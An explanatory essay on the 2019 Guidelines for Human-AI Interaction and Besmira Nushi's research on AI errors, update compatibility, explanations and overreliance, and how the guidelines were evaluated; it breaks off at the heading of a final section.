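# Besmira Nushi and the Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction (2019)

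## The authors, the problem and the 18 guidelines

The Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction are 18 design rules for products that use artificial intelligence. Thirteen researchers, twelve at Microsoft and one, Dan Weld, at the University of Washington, presented them in Glasgow in May 2019 at CHI, the main academic conference on human-computer interaction, where they received an honorable mention. In *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019) apply the rules to "AI-infused systems", meaning products with AI features that people use directly. Examples include autocomplete on a phone and the part of an email program that picks out important messages. Each rule is short enough to check against a product's screen. "Support efficient dismissal", for instance, means that people should be able to get rid of an unwanted suggestion easily. Five of the rules concern what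 a product should let people do when the AI is wrong or unsure.

Besmira Nushi, one of the thirteen authors, is a computer scientist from Albania who has spent much of her career studying how machine-learning systems fail. According to her Microsoft Research profile, she studied in Tirana, Aachen and Trento before taking her doctorate at ETH Zurich in 2016. Her dissertation, *Quality Control and Optimization for Hybrid Crowd-Machine Learning Systems*, is about crowdsourcing, which means paying many people online to do small tasks such as labelling pictures. Machine-learning models need such labels for training, but they cost money and some are wrong. Nushi modelled workers in groups, because people's answers are often correlated, and worked out how to spread a limited budget across the groups.

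The last part of the thesis, which is closer to the guidelines, concerns systems built from several machine-learning components. An engineer who sees a bad result from such a system may not know which component to repair. Nushi's test case was a program that writes captions for images. She had crowd workers simulate a repair to one component, fed the repaired output back into the running system, and measured how much the final captions improved. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, one of her mentors during an internship there, co-examined the thesis. He is also the last-named author of the 2019 paper and wrote its main forerunner.

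After her doctorate, Nushi joined Microsoft Research, where she worked on tools that help engineers find where a model fails and on human-AI collaboration, including how people learn when to rely on a model. She was still presenting work from Microsoft in April 2025. By that October she was at the chipmaker NVIDIA, her listed affiliation in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025). Her Bluesky account lists her field there as AI and responsible AI (Nushi, 2025). The NVIDIA paper is about detecting when a language model's training data included a benchmark's questions, which inflates its score on that benchmark. The test places other items from the same benchmark before a question. This usually makes a model more confident if it has never seen the benchmark, but often makes it less confident if it has memorized it.

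Nushi is listed fifth among the authors. Microsoft Research's announcement of the work, *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design*, names Saleema Amershi as the lead researcher. The paper gives the number of team members who carried out each step but not their names, so there is no basis for crediting Nushi with any particular guideline.

### Why AI features break older usability rules

Designers had rules for usable software long before 2019. Amershi and colleagues cite a 1988 book by Donald Norman and a 1990 paper by Jakob Nielsen and Rolf Molich. They argue that AI features have difficulty meeting two principles from this tradition, consistency and error prevention.

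A consistent interface looks and behaves the same way each time, so people can rely on what they have already learned about it. AI features are often inconsistent. A speech or image recognizer may respond differently because of a change in noise or lighting that the user didn't notice. Autocomplete may suggest different words for the same text after an update to its language model. Two people who type the same query into a search engine may get different results because the engine personalizes them. The paper cites earlier research that links this kind of unpredictability to confusion, loss of confidence and, eventually, people abandoning the product. But designers can't simply remove all the inconsistency, because people want some of it, such as new recommendations from a music service.

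Error prevention is the harder case. In ordinary software, a designer can often block a mistake in advance, say by disabling a button until the form is complete. Designers can't count on doing this with machine learning. In Microsoft Research's podcast interview *Adaptive systems, machine learning and collaborative AI with Dr. Besmira Nushi* (2019), Nushi points out that a model can make mistakes even when its code has no bugs. There may have been too little training data, or the data may not resemble the world in which people use the product. Engineers write the procedure that learns from the data, and that procedure produces the function that runs, so there may be no faulty line of code to fix.

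These mistakes are either false negatives, where the system fails to act when the person wants it to, or false positives, where it acts when the person doesn't want it to. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes LookOut, which worked alongside Microsoft's Outlook email program. When someone opened a message, LookOut used the text to estimate the probability that they would want to see the calendar or make an appointment. If the probability was high enough, it opened the calendar and filled in a draft. Doing nothing when a friend wrote to propose lunch on Friday would be a false negative. Opening the calendar when the friend wrote only to say how good last Friday's lunch was would be a false positive.

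Horvitz treated the choice between acting and waiting as a problem in decision theory. Let p be the probability that the user wants to schedule something, given the message. There are four possible outcomes, since the user either wants the service or doesn't and the system either acts or doesn't, and each outcome has a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. The two options then have these expected utilities:

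- acting: p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)
- waiting: p × u(wait, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(wait, unwanted)

The two expressions are straight lines in p that cross at a threshold, p*. The system should act when p is above p* and wait when it is below. If a is the utility lost through an unwanted action and b is the utility lost through a missed one, then p* = a / (a + b). For example, if a missed appointment is three times as bad as an unwanted calendar window, p* is 1/4, and LookOut should open the calendar whenever p is above 25%.

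That is the best policy available, but it still produces many errors. Even if the probabilities are accurate, about three in four of the calendar windows opened for messages just above the threshold will be unwanted. Raising the threshold reduces unwanted windows but increases missed appointments. Only a classifier that could perfectly distinguish the two kinds of message would eliminate both errors. A designer therefore has to assume that both will reach the user and plan for what happens when they do.

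Horvitz did plan for it. Besides acting or waiting, LookOut could ask the user. When it could not work out a day and time from the message, it showed a whole week of the calendar and left the rest to the user. An icon stayed on the screen so that people could start the service themselves when it failed to start, and if they ignored a question, it disappeared after a while. The paper sets out twelve principles in this spirit for "mixed-initiative" interfaces, in which either the person or the software may take the next step. Amershi and colleagues call it the closest work to their own and say that 8 of their 18 guidelines map to its principles.

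### From 168 recommendations to 18 rules

In the twenty years after Horvitz's paper, researchers published plenty of design advice, but it was hard to find. Amershi and colleagues describe suggestions scattered over many conferences, often in the closing pages of papers about something else, where a working designer was unlikely to look. It was also unclear how far advice for one kind of product applied to another. They cite a 2012 study by Andrea Bunt and colleagues suggesting that explanations, which had shown promise in medical and financial decision aids, may matter less in a movie recommender, where a bad recommendation does little harm.

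The team collected recommendations from industry guidelines (Microsoft's and other companies'), public articles on AI design and scholarly papers. They also checked the themes in the industry material against a sample of AI products and against customers' reviews and bug reports. The search produced 168 candidates, which three team members sorted into 35 clusters of related ideas. The team then dropped clusters that were too vague to design for directly ("build trust"), applied to only one sort of product ("establish that the bot is not human") or had nothing specifically to do with AI ("display output effectively"). They wrote up each of the remaining 20 concepts as a phrase or a sentence.

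Next the team tested the draft with a modified heuristic evaluation. The standard version is a cheap usability test, with no laboratory or recruited users, in which a few evaluators check a product against a short list of rules and note where it breaks them. The team was mainly testing the list itself, so the evaluators looked for applications of each rule as well as violations, and noted where the rule was unclear. Eleven team members each spent an hour evaluating products they had chosen themselves. The 13 products included email filters, a navigation system, photo organizers and a social network's news feed.

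The team merged, deleted and split rules to get from 20 to 18. They merged "Fallback to a human where appropriate" and a rule about telling users when to take control into what became G10, on doing less when in doubt. They also merged two rules about privacy settings into G17, on global controls. They deleted "be especially conservative in the beginning" because they found no usable example of it in the products, though they considered it important for the people who build the underlying model.

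This selection method has two drawbacks. The people who drafted the list also evaluated it, and a rule's chances of being kept depended partly on whether they could find products that already followed it, which favors established practice over rules that products should follow but don't. Merging rules also hid some of their content. For example, the final wording of G10 doesn't mention handing a task over to a human.

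The team then rewrote the surviving rules in a common format. Each rule had to describe an action in about three to ten words, starting with a verb, with one further sentence to clear up ambiguities. Conjunctions were not allowed, because a designer might find that a product followed one part of a compound rule and broke another. For example, a voice assistant that is easy to wake but hard to silence would only partly follow the early draft rule "allow efficient invocation, correction, and dismissal". The team split that draft into G7 for calling up the service, G8 for dismissing it and G9 for correcting what it did.

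Later, a study with 49 practitioners and a review by 11 experts changed some of the wording but left the number of guidelines at 18. The table groups the final titles by the paper's four stages of use, with a short explanation of each.

| Stage | Guideline | In other words |
|---|---|---|
| Initially | G1 Make clear what the system can do | Which tasks it can handle |
| | G2 Make clear how well the system can do what it can do | How often it may make mistakes |
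| During interaction | G3 Time services based on context | Act or interrupt at a moment that suits the user's task |
| | G4 Show contextually relevant information | For example, local show times for a film search |
| | G5 Match relevant social norms | Manners that fit the user's culture |
| | G6 Mitigate social biases | No unfair stereotypes in language or behavior |
| When wrong | G7 Support efficient invocation | Easy to call up when needed |
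| | G8 Support efficient dismissal | Easy to close or ignore |
| | G9 Support efficient correction | Easy to edit, refine or recover from |
| | G10 Scope services when in doubt | Ask, or do less, when the user's goal is unclear |
| | G11 Make clear why the system did what it did | An explanation within reach |
| Over time | G12 Remember recent interactions | The user can refer back to them |
| | G13 Learn from user behavior | Personalize from past actions |
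| | G14 Update and adapt cautiously | Few disruptive changes |
| | G15 Encourage granular feedback | Reactions to single results, during normal use |
| | G16 Convey the consequences of user actions | For example, that hiding an ad affects later ads |
| | G17 Provide global controls | Settings for what the AI monitors and how it behaves |
| | G18 Notify users about changes | Word of new or updated capabilities |

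The team did not keep strictly to its own pattern. G14 has an "and" in it, and G2 runs to twelve words. These exceptions matter less than the kind of rule the pattern excludes. Mihaela Vorvoreanu, a co-author, explained in Microsoft Research's announcement that the team wanted rules that were "specific and observable" in the user interface. Amershi and colleagues therefore left out Horvitz's principle of weighing costs, benefits and uncertainties before acting, which is the calculation behind p*, because it is part of the model and cannot be seen on the screen. The 2019 list covers what people can do about a badly timed calendar window, but not the threshold that produced it.

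The guidelines can also conflict. A product that uses a complex model to learn from its users (G13) may be unable to show them what a given click will do (G16), and the list has no ranking to settle such conflicts. Microsoft Research therefore warned against using it as a simple checklist and presented it as a way to start conversations between designers and engineers. The authors also expected that voice products and high-risk fields such as robot-assisted surgery might need additional guidelines.

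The wording of the two lists suggests that the eight guidelines the authors linked to Horvitz's 1999 principles are G3, G5, G7, G8, G9, G10, G12 and G13, each of which closely resembles one of his twelve. If so, most of what the later list adds is about telling people what a system can do and how it is changing, and giving them control over it. The "when wrong" group is the oldest, with four of its five guidelines dating from the time of LookOut. Only G11, on explanations, has no counterpart among the twelve.

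## What the guidelines ask of a system that makes errors

The "when wrong" guidelines, G7 to G11, are based on the premise that users will encounter errors however good the engineers are. How much trouble those errors cause depends on how often the AI errs and how bad each error is for the user. Engineers can make errors rarer by improving the model, while the guidelines are mostly about designing the system so that users can quickly escape or repair an error. For example, a phone keyboard that gets one word in ten wrong is tolerable if a single tap restores what the person typed, but maddening if they have to retype it.

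### A remedy for each kind of error

G7 is meant for cases where a system fails to offer help that someone needs, and it calls for an easy way to request that help. Amershi and colleagues include examples in their appendix from practitioners who tested popular products. One tester used a navigation app that remembers where people park. When the app failed to remember, the tester could find no way to make it save the spot.

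G8 is about making unwanted help easy to dismiss. One voice assistant followed the guideline by no longer listening if the user said "nevermind" or said nothing at all. An autocomplete feature violated it because the tester could get rid of its suggestions only by closing the whole keyboard.

G9, on easy correction, covers cases where the system offers the right service at the right moment but gets the result wrong. The navigation app did well here because a user could fix a wrong parking spot by dragging it on the map. An activity tracker did badly because its user could only delete a wrong step count, not edit it.

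Under G11, a system should explain what it did when people can't account for it, whether or not it made a mistake. One shopping site had a "Why recommended" link beside its suggestions. An email filter gave no reason for marking a message as unimportant, so its user couldn't tell whether the sender or the content was responsible and had little idea what to correct.

### Doing less when in doubt

G10 applies before anything has gone wrong. Under it, a system that is unsure what the user wants should check with them or do less. In the appendix's example, an autocomplete feature offers three or four words instead of inserting one.

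Some invented numbers show when this is the better design. Suppose autocomplete picks the right word with probability p. A wrong insertion costs the user 5 seconds, a right one costs nothing, and choosing from a list always costs 1 second. The expected costs are:

- inserting the word: 5 × (1 − p) seconds
- showing the list: 1 second

If the right word is always on the list, the list is better when 5(1 − p) > 1, or p < 0.8. At p = 0.7, correcting wrong insertions takes 1.5 seconds on average, so the list saves half a second. At p = 0.9, correction takes only 0.5 seconds on average, so the list wastes time. The threshold also depends on how easily the user can correct an error (G9). If a better undo button cuts the time to fix a wrong insertion to 2 seconds, the list is better only when p < 0.5, so the system can insert words it is less sure of.

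Amershi and colleagues suggest that a product show several options until its model is good enough to act alone. But the 18 guidelines don't cover when to make that switch, because the team left out Horvitz's cost-benefit principle.

G10 also has a gap, because its description covers uncertainty "about a user's goals" but not uncertainty about the system's own answer. When a doctor uses software to read medical scans, the goal is clearly a diagnosis, but the diagnosis itself may be uncertain. The sensible way for the software to do less may then be to leave the case to the doctor. The draft rule on falling back to a human, which the team merged into G10, would have covered this.

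Any version of G10 needs a usable signal of doubt, and language models don't always provide one. Nushi described research that might help in a 2024 talk, *Evaluation and Understanding of Foundation Models*. Her team had tested language models on requests with several conditions attached, and the models of the time met the conditions in only half the cases. The team also examined attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs different parts of its input, and found weak attention patterns wherever factual errors occurred. Nushi presented this finding as a guide to improving the models. A product that could detect these patterns while running might also use them to decide when to hold back.

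### Knowing when the AI will be wrong

Under G2, one of the "initially" guidelines, designers should tell people how often the AI may make mistakes. Nushi's own research suggests that people who make the final decision also need to know which answers to doubt. In her 2019 podcast interview with Microsoft Research, she named "predictability of errors" as a goal alongside accuracy. She gave the example of software that guesses gender from photos. When engineers trained it only on pictures of celebrities, it had a much higher error rate for women with short hair, no eye makeup and no smile. Because a single accuracy figure doesn't show such differences, Nushi wanted reports that break performance down, so that a user might read that a system is 90% accurate for one group and 50% accurate for people standing in a particular pose.

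In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) ran experiments to test whether people can learn such patterns from experience. They call the division between the inputs a model gets right and those it gets wrong the model's error boundary. A user's mental model is their working idea of where that boundary lies. Users accept wrong answers if that idea is too generous and reject right ones if it is too strict.

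The experiments used an online game in which workers inspected objects on an assembly line, with advice from an AI named Marvin. For each object, a worker could accept Marvin's verdict or press "compute" to get the correct one. Accepting a correct verdict earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing. The researchers assigned the defects at random, so workers could learn when to trust Marvin but not how to spot defects themselves.

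On average they did learn. One worker faced a Marvin that failed on small circles. After some losses the worker began overriding it on small red circles, then on small blue ones, and finally worked out that color was irrelevant. The team varied three properties of the task:

- **Simplicity of the pattern.** Workers scored higher when errors followed one rule ("red and square") than when they followed two ("red and square, or small and circle").
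- **Number of visible features.** Scores generally fell as the objects acquired more features, since there were more patterns to consider.
- **Randomness.** If Marvin erred only on objects that fitted the rule, though not on all of them, more workers made the right choice as the game went on. If it also erred on 15% of the other objects, the share of workers choosing correctly stayed near half.

The payoffs may explain part of the last result. When Marvin is right on 85% of the objects outside the rule, accepting its verdict on them earns an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when it is always right. So workers in the random condition had less to gain and a harder pattern to learn. The experiment had only 25 workers per condition, and the team discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove spam, which may also have removed some honest workers who learned slowly.

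Two models with the same accuracy can plausibly be very different to work with. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues argue that predictable performance may be worth a slight loss of accuracy. The evidence on error patterns has grown slowly, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) still describes little prior research comparing them.

### When a better model makes the team worse

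A user's mental model of an AI's errors is useful only while the AI keeps making the same kinds of errors. Under G14, designers should limit disruptive changes when the AI updates or adapts. The appendix describes a visible disruption, in which a shopper who had been browsing tennis balls clicked on one camera and every recommendation switched to electronics. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), the workshop version of *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied a disruption that users may not see. They imagine a doctor whose software predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. Over a year, the doctor learns to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, and the doctor keeps trusting it.

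The paper measures this with a compatibility score for an old model h₁ and its replacement h₂:

C(h₁, h₂) = (cases that both models get right) / (cases that h₁ gets right)

A score of 1 means that the update introduces no new errors. However, the score counts new errors without regard to whether the user was still checking those cases. In the doctor's case, the old model is right about 95 of 100 patients and the new one is wrong about 2. Even if both new errors fall on patients the old model got right, the score is 93/95, or about 98%, whether or not the doctor was still checking those patients. The paper also defines "local" compatibility, which requires the new model to stay right only on cases where the user trusts the AI, but notes that developers may find it too difficult to track every user's mental model. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) addresses this problem by adapting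 the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy to individual users, such as a doctor who deals mainly with moles on the face.

Bansal and colleagues used the assembly-line game again to measure the effect on people. Marvin began with 80% accuracy, so accepting its answers blindly would earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). After 75 of the 150 rounds, its accuracy rose to 85%. For one group of workers, the updated Marvin made only some of its old errors. If it had failed on all blue squares, for example, it now failed only on small ones. For another group, the update introduced errors in new places. The first group's performance improved. The second group did worse than workers who kept the 80% model throughout, because it had to learn a new pattern of errors while losing 16 cents per mistake. Performance then stabilized, so some of the harm may be temporary.

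The team also checked whether ordinary training produces compatible updates. They trained a model on 200 examples and a replacement on 5,000, and averaged the results over 500 runs. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Prediction | Type of model | Old performance | New performance | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
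| Credit risk | Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Death in hospital | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Credit risk | Neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Death in hospital | Neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Every replacement performed better but introduced many new errors. In the worst case, the new model got wrong 60% of the cases that the old one got right. Going from 200 to 5,000 examples is a bigger change than most product updates, so these scores probably overstate the usual problem.

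Training normally minimizes a loss L, which grows as the model's predictions get worse. The proposed remedy minimizes L + λD instead, where D is the same loss counted only on cases that the old model got right. A larger λ penalizes new errors more heavily. In the tests, developers could gain some compatibility with little drop in performance, but high compatibility required a large drop. In the podcast, Nushi said that engineers can build compatibility scores into training, as here, or use them to choose among finished models. In her 2024 talk, she said that model updates may matter as much as the quality of the model under test.

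### Do explanations help people catch errors?

G11 is the hardest of the five to defend as a protection against errors. The danger in AI advice is overreliance, or accepting the AI's output when it is wrong. *Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the remedies into those that get people to weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them understand the system, for instance through explanations. The hope is that a bad explanation will put people on their guard.

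Early experiments seemed to support this, but *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which Nushi co-authored, identified a flaw in them. The AI was usually much more accurate than the people it advised. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. When the AI is that much more accurate, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, even if they understand nothing.

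The team chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, and recruited 1,626 participants online. Some judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive, a task on which the AI was right 84% of the time. Others answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test, on which the AI was right 65% of the time. One group in each task worked alone, and another saw the AI's answer and its confidence. The remaining groups also saw explanations, which were highlighted phrases for the reviews and short written arguments for the logic questions.

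The AI's help made people more accurate. On beer reviews, people working alone were 82% accurate, and those who saw the AI's answer and confidence were 89% accurate, better than either people or the AI alone. Adding an explanation gave 88%, which is not a significant difference. None of the explanations, including those written by a human expert, significantly improved on showing confidence in any of the tasks. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly canceled out. On the book reviews, however, most of the AI's errors were on reviews that people found easy, and the explanations helped them when the AI was wrong.

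The team also tried an adaptive explanation, similar in intent to G10, which included reasons for the second-best answer when the AI's confidence was low. People were less likely to agree with the AI in those cases, but their final accuracy didn't rise significantly, perhaps because a person who doubts the AI still has to find the right answer.

Research on newer systems has found much the same. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult questions along with answers from a fictional language model. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Clickable sources worked better, increasing reliance on right answers and reducing it on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, although only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so. In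 *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference small enough to be chance. This result is more favorable to explanations because they helped with good advice without measurable harm on bad advice, but the study found no sign that they helped people tell good advice from bad.

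Defenders of explanations reply that these experiments tested the wrong kind of explanation. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. If reading the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, many will accept the AI's answer. They criticize earlier studies that used reading tasks, where following the AI's argument was about as much work as answering the question. They then ran five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations made no difference to overreliance on easy mazes but reduced it on harder ones, especially when the explanation was easier to follow. Higher pay for correct answers also reduced it.

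This is a good reply, and Nushi and her co-authors had partly anticipated it. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal and colleagues warned that inspecting an explanation can take as long as solving the task yourself. The pay in the beer experiment also fits the argument. Copying the AI on all 50 reviews would have earned $2.10 in payments for correct answers, while a perfect score would have earned $3.50 with the bonus. But people working alone were no more accurate than the AI, so most had little to gain by ignoring it and reading everything carefully. It is unclear how far the maze result extends, because a route through a maze is much easier to check than to find, which isn't true of many medical or legal judgments. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) adds that past studies have mostly used multiple-choice decisions, which leaves out much of what people now do with language models.

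An alternative is to force people to think first, for example by making them wait for the AI's explanation. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, earlier research found that such measures reduced reliance on wrong answers but also on right ones, and that people did best under the conditions they liked least. *Is That Clear?* (2026) likewise separates what people enjoy using from what helps them rely on AI appropriately. A company that judges a feature by user satisfaction could easily pick the wrong design.

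How much of this counts against G11 depends on what the explanation is for. The guideline recommends giving users access to the reason "why the AI system behaved as it did", as with the "Why recommended" link. Many of the explanations in these experiments were instead arguments that an answer was correct. The ones for the law school questions came from a test-preparation book and had no connection to how the model worked. A shopper who learns that a recommendation is based on an old purchase can use this to change what the site suggests, but the experiments provide little evidence about that use. They are more relevant to products that give advice, where a designer could follow G11 exactly and make people more likely to accept a wrong answer.

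## What the tests of the guidelines showed

Amershi and colleagues describe their 18 guidelines as "validated through multiple rounds of evaluation". They tested whether the guidelines are relevant to real products and whether designers understand them, but not whether following them makes products better for users. The first two don't imply the third, because a designer might understand a guideline and find many apps that break it even if users don't care. The first experiments on whether the guidelines help users appeared in 2023.

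### Are the guidelines relevant to real products?

To test whether the guidelines were relevant, the team recruited 49 practitioners, mostly people who research or design user interfaces. It chose 20 popular products, two in each of ten categories such as email, navigation and voice assistants, and assigned each participant one AI feature of a product they already knew. Participants first read a document with examples of each guideline being applied and violated. They then had a week to do about an hour's work. For each guideline, they decided whether it applied to their feature. If it did, they described examples and rated each example on a five-point scale from "clearly violated" to "clearly applied".

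Participants found 679 examples in popular products, made up of 313 applications of the guidelines, 277 violations and 89 neutral ratings. The products therefore broke the guidelines almost as often as they followed them. The team's total of 785 also includes 106 judgments that a guideline did not apply.

Products mostly followed G1 (say what the system can do), G4 (show relevant information) and G12 (remember recent interactions). They often violated G2 (say how well it works), G11 (explain what it did) and G17 (provide global controls). One navigation app called its suggested route the "best route" without giving the criteria, and an email filter could only be turned on or off. "Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction" notes that G11 had one of the highest numbers of violations even though explanations were an active area of research. It adds that some companies have a reason to withhold explanations,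 since website owners could exploit a search engine that explained its rankings.

Participants most often marked G3, G5 and G6 as not applying. G3, on timing, matters mainly for products that act without a request, and several participants were testing products that didn't. The responses on G6, about social biases, were less consistent. One participant thought that a navigation app's information could not be biased. Another, also testing a navigation app, objected that users couldn't set their walking speed, so the app was designed as if everyone were healthy. Some participants may therefore have answered "does not apply" because they missed a problem.

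"Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction" states that participants found at least one application or violation of every guideline in every product category, but it also reports no instance of G10 (do less when in doubt) in the two social networks and none of G14 (update cautiously) in the two activity trackers. Its own results therefore cover 178 of the 180 combinations of guideline and category. The difference hardly changes the overall result, but both gaps concern guidelines that are hard to observe. To judge G10, an evaluator has to know when the system is unsure, and one participant said that G14 was difficult to assess in a single session. A model will rarely change during an hour of use, so the study could reveal little about the hidden update problems that Nushi was studying at the time.

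The team also discarded 73 responses in which people had chosen "does not apply" only because they couldn't find an example. That is reasonable when counting how often the guidelines were relevant, but in each of these cases a trained evaluator couldn't check a product against a guideline that the team had written to be checkable.

A more basic limitation is that the test is easy to pass, because violations count as evidence of relevance. If someone proposed that every app should greet its users by name, evaluators would find some apps that did and many that didn't, and the rule would look relevant. The 18 guidelines are more sensible than this rule, but the counts alone can't establish that.

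### Do designers understand them?

The same participants rated each guideline from "very confusing" to "very clear". They rated G5, on social norms, and G6, on social biases, as the least clear. Several said they found it hard to imagine norms other than their own or to recognize where bias might come from. Nushi and her coauthors concluded that a product may need a diverse group of evaluators, or designers with special training, to apply these two guidelines well.

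The team also found 56 cases in which a participant had mistaken one guideline for another. Eight involved G1 and G11, for example. Another seven involved G12 and G13, because participants took "memory" to mean learning over a long period. The team reworded nine guidelines in response. It changed G2 from "Set expectations of quality" to "Make clear how well the system can do what it can do", to parallel G1's "Make clear what the system can do".

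Eleven experts in user experience then compared the old and new wordings. Most preferred the new version of every guideline except G15, and the team kept the new G15 anyway because it was easy to tell apart from G17. Ten of the eleven said that G1 and G2 meant different things, but five still found them hard to distinguish, since one message can fit both. For example, "works best in a quiet room" in a dictation app covers both what the app can do (G1) and how well it can do it (G2). The experts read the revised guidelines but did not apply them to products, so there is less evidence for the final wording of these nine than for that of the other nine.

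Both groups came from one large software company, evidently Microsoft. The team recruited the 49 practitioners through internal mailing lists and found the 11 experts by snowball sampling, in which participants suggest others. The team defends this sample by arguing that 11 of the 49 practitioners were interns from universities around the world, that company values were unlikely to affect ratings of clarity, and that participants can hardly have received all their training at one firm.

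This deals fairly well with the worry about loyalty, especially since only 2 of the 20 products were Microsoft's. It is less convincing on clarity, because the list drew partly on Microsoft's internal guidelines and some participants may already have known the ideas or phrases. Participants also needed experience with interface research or design and familiarity with usability testing, so the study doesn't show whether a machine-learning engineer at a small firm would understand the guidelines equally well.

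Microsoft's team did more testing than Google or Apple reported. *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (2020) compares the three companies' guidelines and finds that only Microsoft explained how it had developed and evaluated its own.

### Do users prefer products that follow them?

*Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys* (Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of how the guidelines affect users. The team ran a separate experiment on each of the 18 guidelines. Two of the paper's four authors, Mihaela Vorvoreanu and Saleema Amershi, had helped write the original list, but Nushi was not an author. The team assumed from earlier research that the guidelines were effective and wanted to learn how each one affected people's views of a product. The experiments still partly tested that assumption, because users could have preferred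 the products that broke the guidelines.

In a factorial survey, people read short descriptions that differ in chosen respects and then rate what they have read. In the survey for G1, participants read about two presentation apps, each with a "Presenter Coach" that gives feedback while the user rehearses a talk. One coach followed the guideline by announcing that it would comment on speaking speed, filler words such as "um" and inappropriate words. The other said only, "We will help you improve your presentation style." The descriptions were otherwise the same. The apps had the invented names Kelso and Ione, which the researchers assigned at random in case people liked one name better. (Several did like Kelso.)

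Participants rated each app on 13 measures, including trust, usefulness and how much in control they would feel. They then saw the two descriptions side by side and chose the app they would rather use. The researchers also varied the AI's described performance. All participants read that both apps sometimes made mistakes, but some read that the apps worked well most of the time and others read that they sometimes worked well.

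To measure how much a guideline changed the ratings, the researchers used generalized eta-squared. Leaving aside the difference in AI performance, it is roughly:

η²G = (variation due to the guideline) / (variation due to the guideline + all other variation in the ratings)

Suppose that the app following the guideline averages 5 out of 7 and the other averages 4, with a standard deviation of 1.5 for each. Each average is half a point from the overall mean, so the guideline contributes a variance of 0.5² = 0.25. The remaining variance is 1.5² = 2.25, and η²G is 0.25 / 2.5 = 0.10. Li and colleagues call values from 0.02 small, from 0.13 medium and from 0.26 large, and treat anything below 0.02 as unsubstantiated. The one-point difference in this example would therefore be a small effect.

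In the G1 survey, 55 of 64 people (86%) preferred the coach with the specific description, but their ratings of the two apps barely differed. Only three of the 13 measures showed even a small effect, and none of the differences was statistically significant. People can choose one product over another because of a very slight preference, so a large majority doesn't imply a large improvement. Twelve people chose the specific coach because they expected more detailed feedback from it. They seem to have chosen what they took to be a better feature, although the researchers had meant to vary only how clearly the app described the feature.

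Across the 16 surveys that worked, the team analyzed 1,043 responses from people recruited on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. In 904 of these responses (87%), the person preferred the product that followed the guideline. The table shows the results for the "when wrong" guidelines, with G4 for contrast.

| Guideline | Product that followed it | Product that broke it | Preferred the first | Example of an effect (η²G) |
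|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Invocation | Button to request slide designs | No button | 97% | Feeling in control, 0.21 |
| G8 Dismissal | Button to hide slide designs | No button | 92% | Feeling in control, 0.23 |
| G9 Correction | User can adjust a suggested layout | User can't adjust it | 93% | Feeling in control, 0.32 |
| G10 Doing less when in doubt | List of words when unsure | Inserts its best guess | 94% | Feeling in control, 0.20 |
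| G11 Explanation | Explanation available for suggested charts | No explanation | 98% | Trust, 0.14 |
| G4 Relevant information | Acronym definitions from the user's workplace | Definitions from a standard dictionary | 61% | None substantiated |

The results for G7 to G9 are strong but not very surprising. In each case, the two products were the same except that one let the user do something extra. The descriptions mentioned no drawback to this ability, such as a more crowded screen, so readers had little reason to choose the product without it. Readers of the G10 descriptions also didn't have to spend time picking from a list, which is what makes the choice difficult in a real keyboard.

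When following a guideline had an obvious drawback, people were more divided. Of the 26 who preferred the standard acronym dictionary, 11 thought the tailored version was too limiting, 6 worried about trust or errors, and 4 were concerned about privacy. In the survey for G5, a writing assistant displayed either "Consider using..." or "You made a mistake." The polite version got 74% of the votes, but 13 of the 18 people who chose the blunt one liked its tone, which some took as a sign of confidence.

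The table doesn't show that G11 is more valuable than G4, because each survey had its own participants and descriptions, and often a different product. A different acronym tool might have done much better. Li and colleagues say that their design doesn't allow comparisons between guidelines, although they come close to making one when they write that the results support G6 to G9 "strongly and enthusiastically".

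The G11 result also needs careful interpretation because participants never saw an explanation. They read only that one was available, and this was enough to increase their trust. Li and colleagues call this concerning, since people might trust a system merely because it offers explanations, even uninformative ones. Higher trust counted as an improvement in the survey, but it is harmful if it leads people to accept wrong answers, as explanations did in some of the experiments on overreliance. The near-unanimous approval of G11 is therefore good evidence that people want explanations, but it doesn't show that explanations help them make better decisions.

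### The surveys that failed

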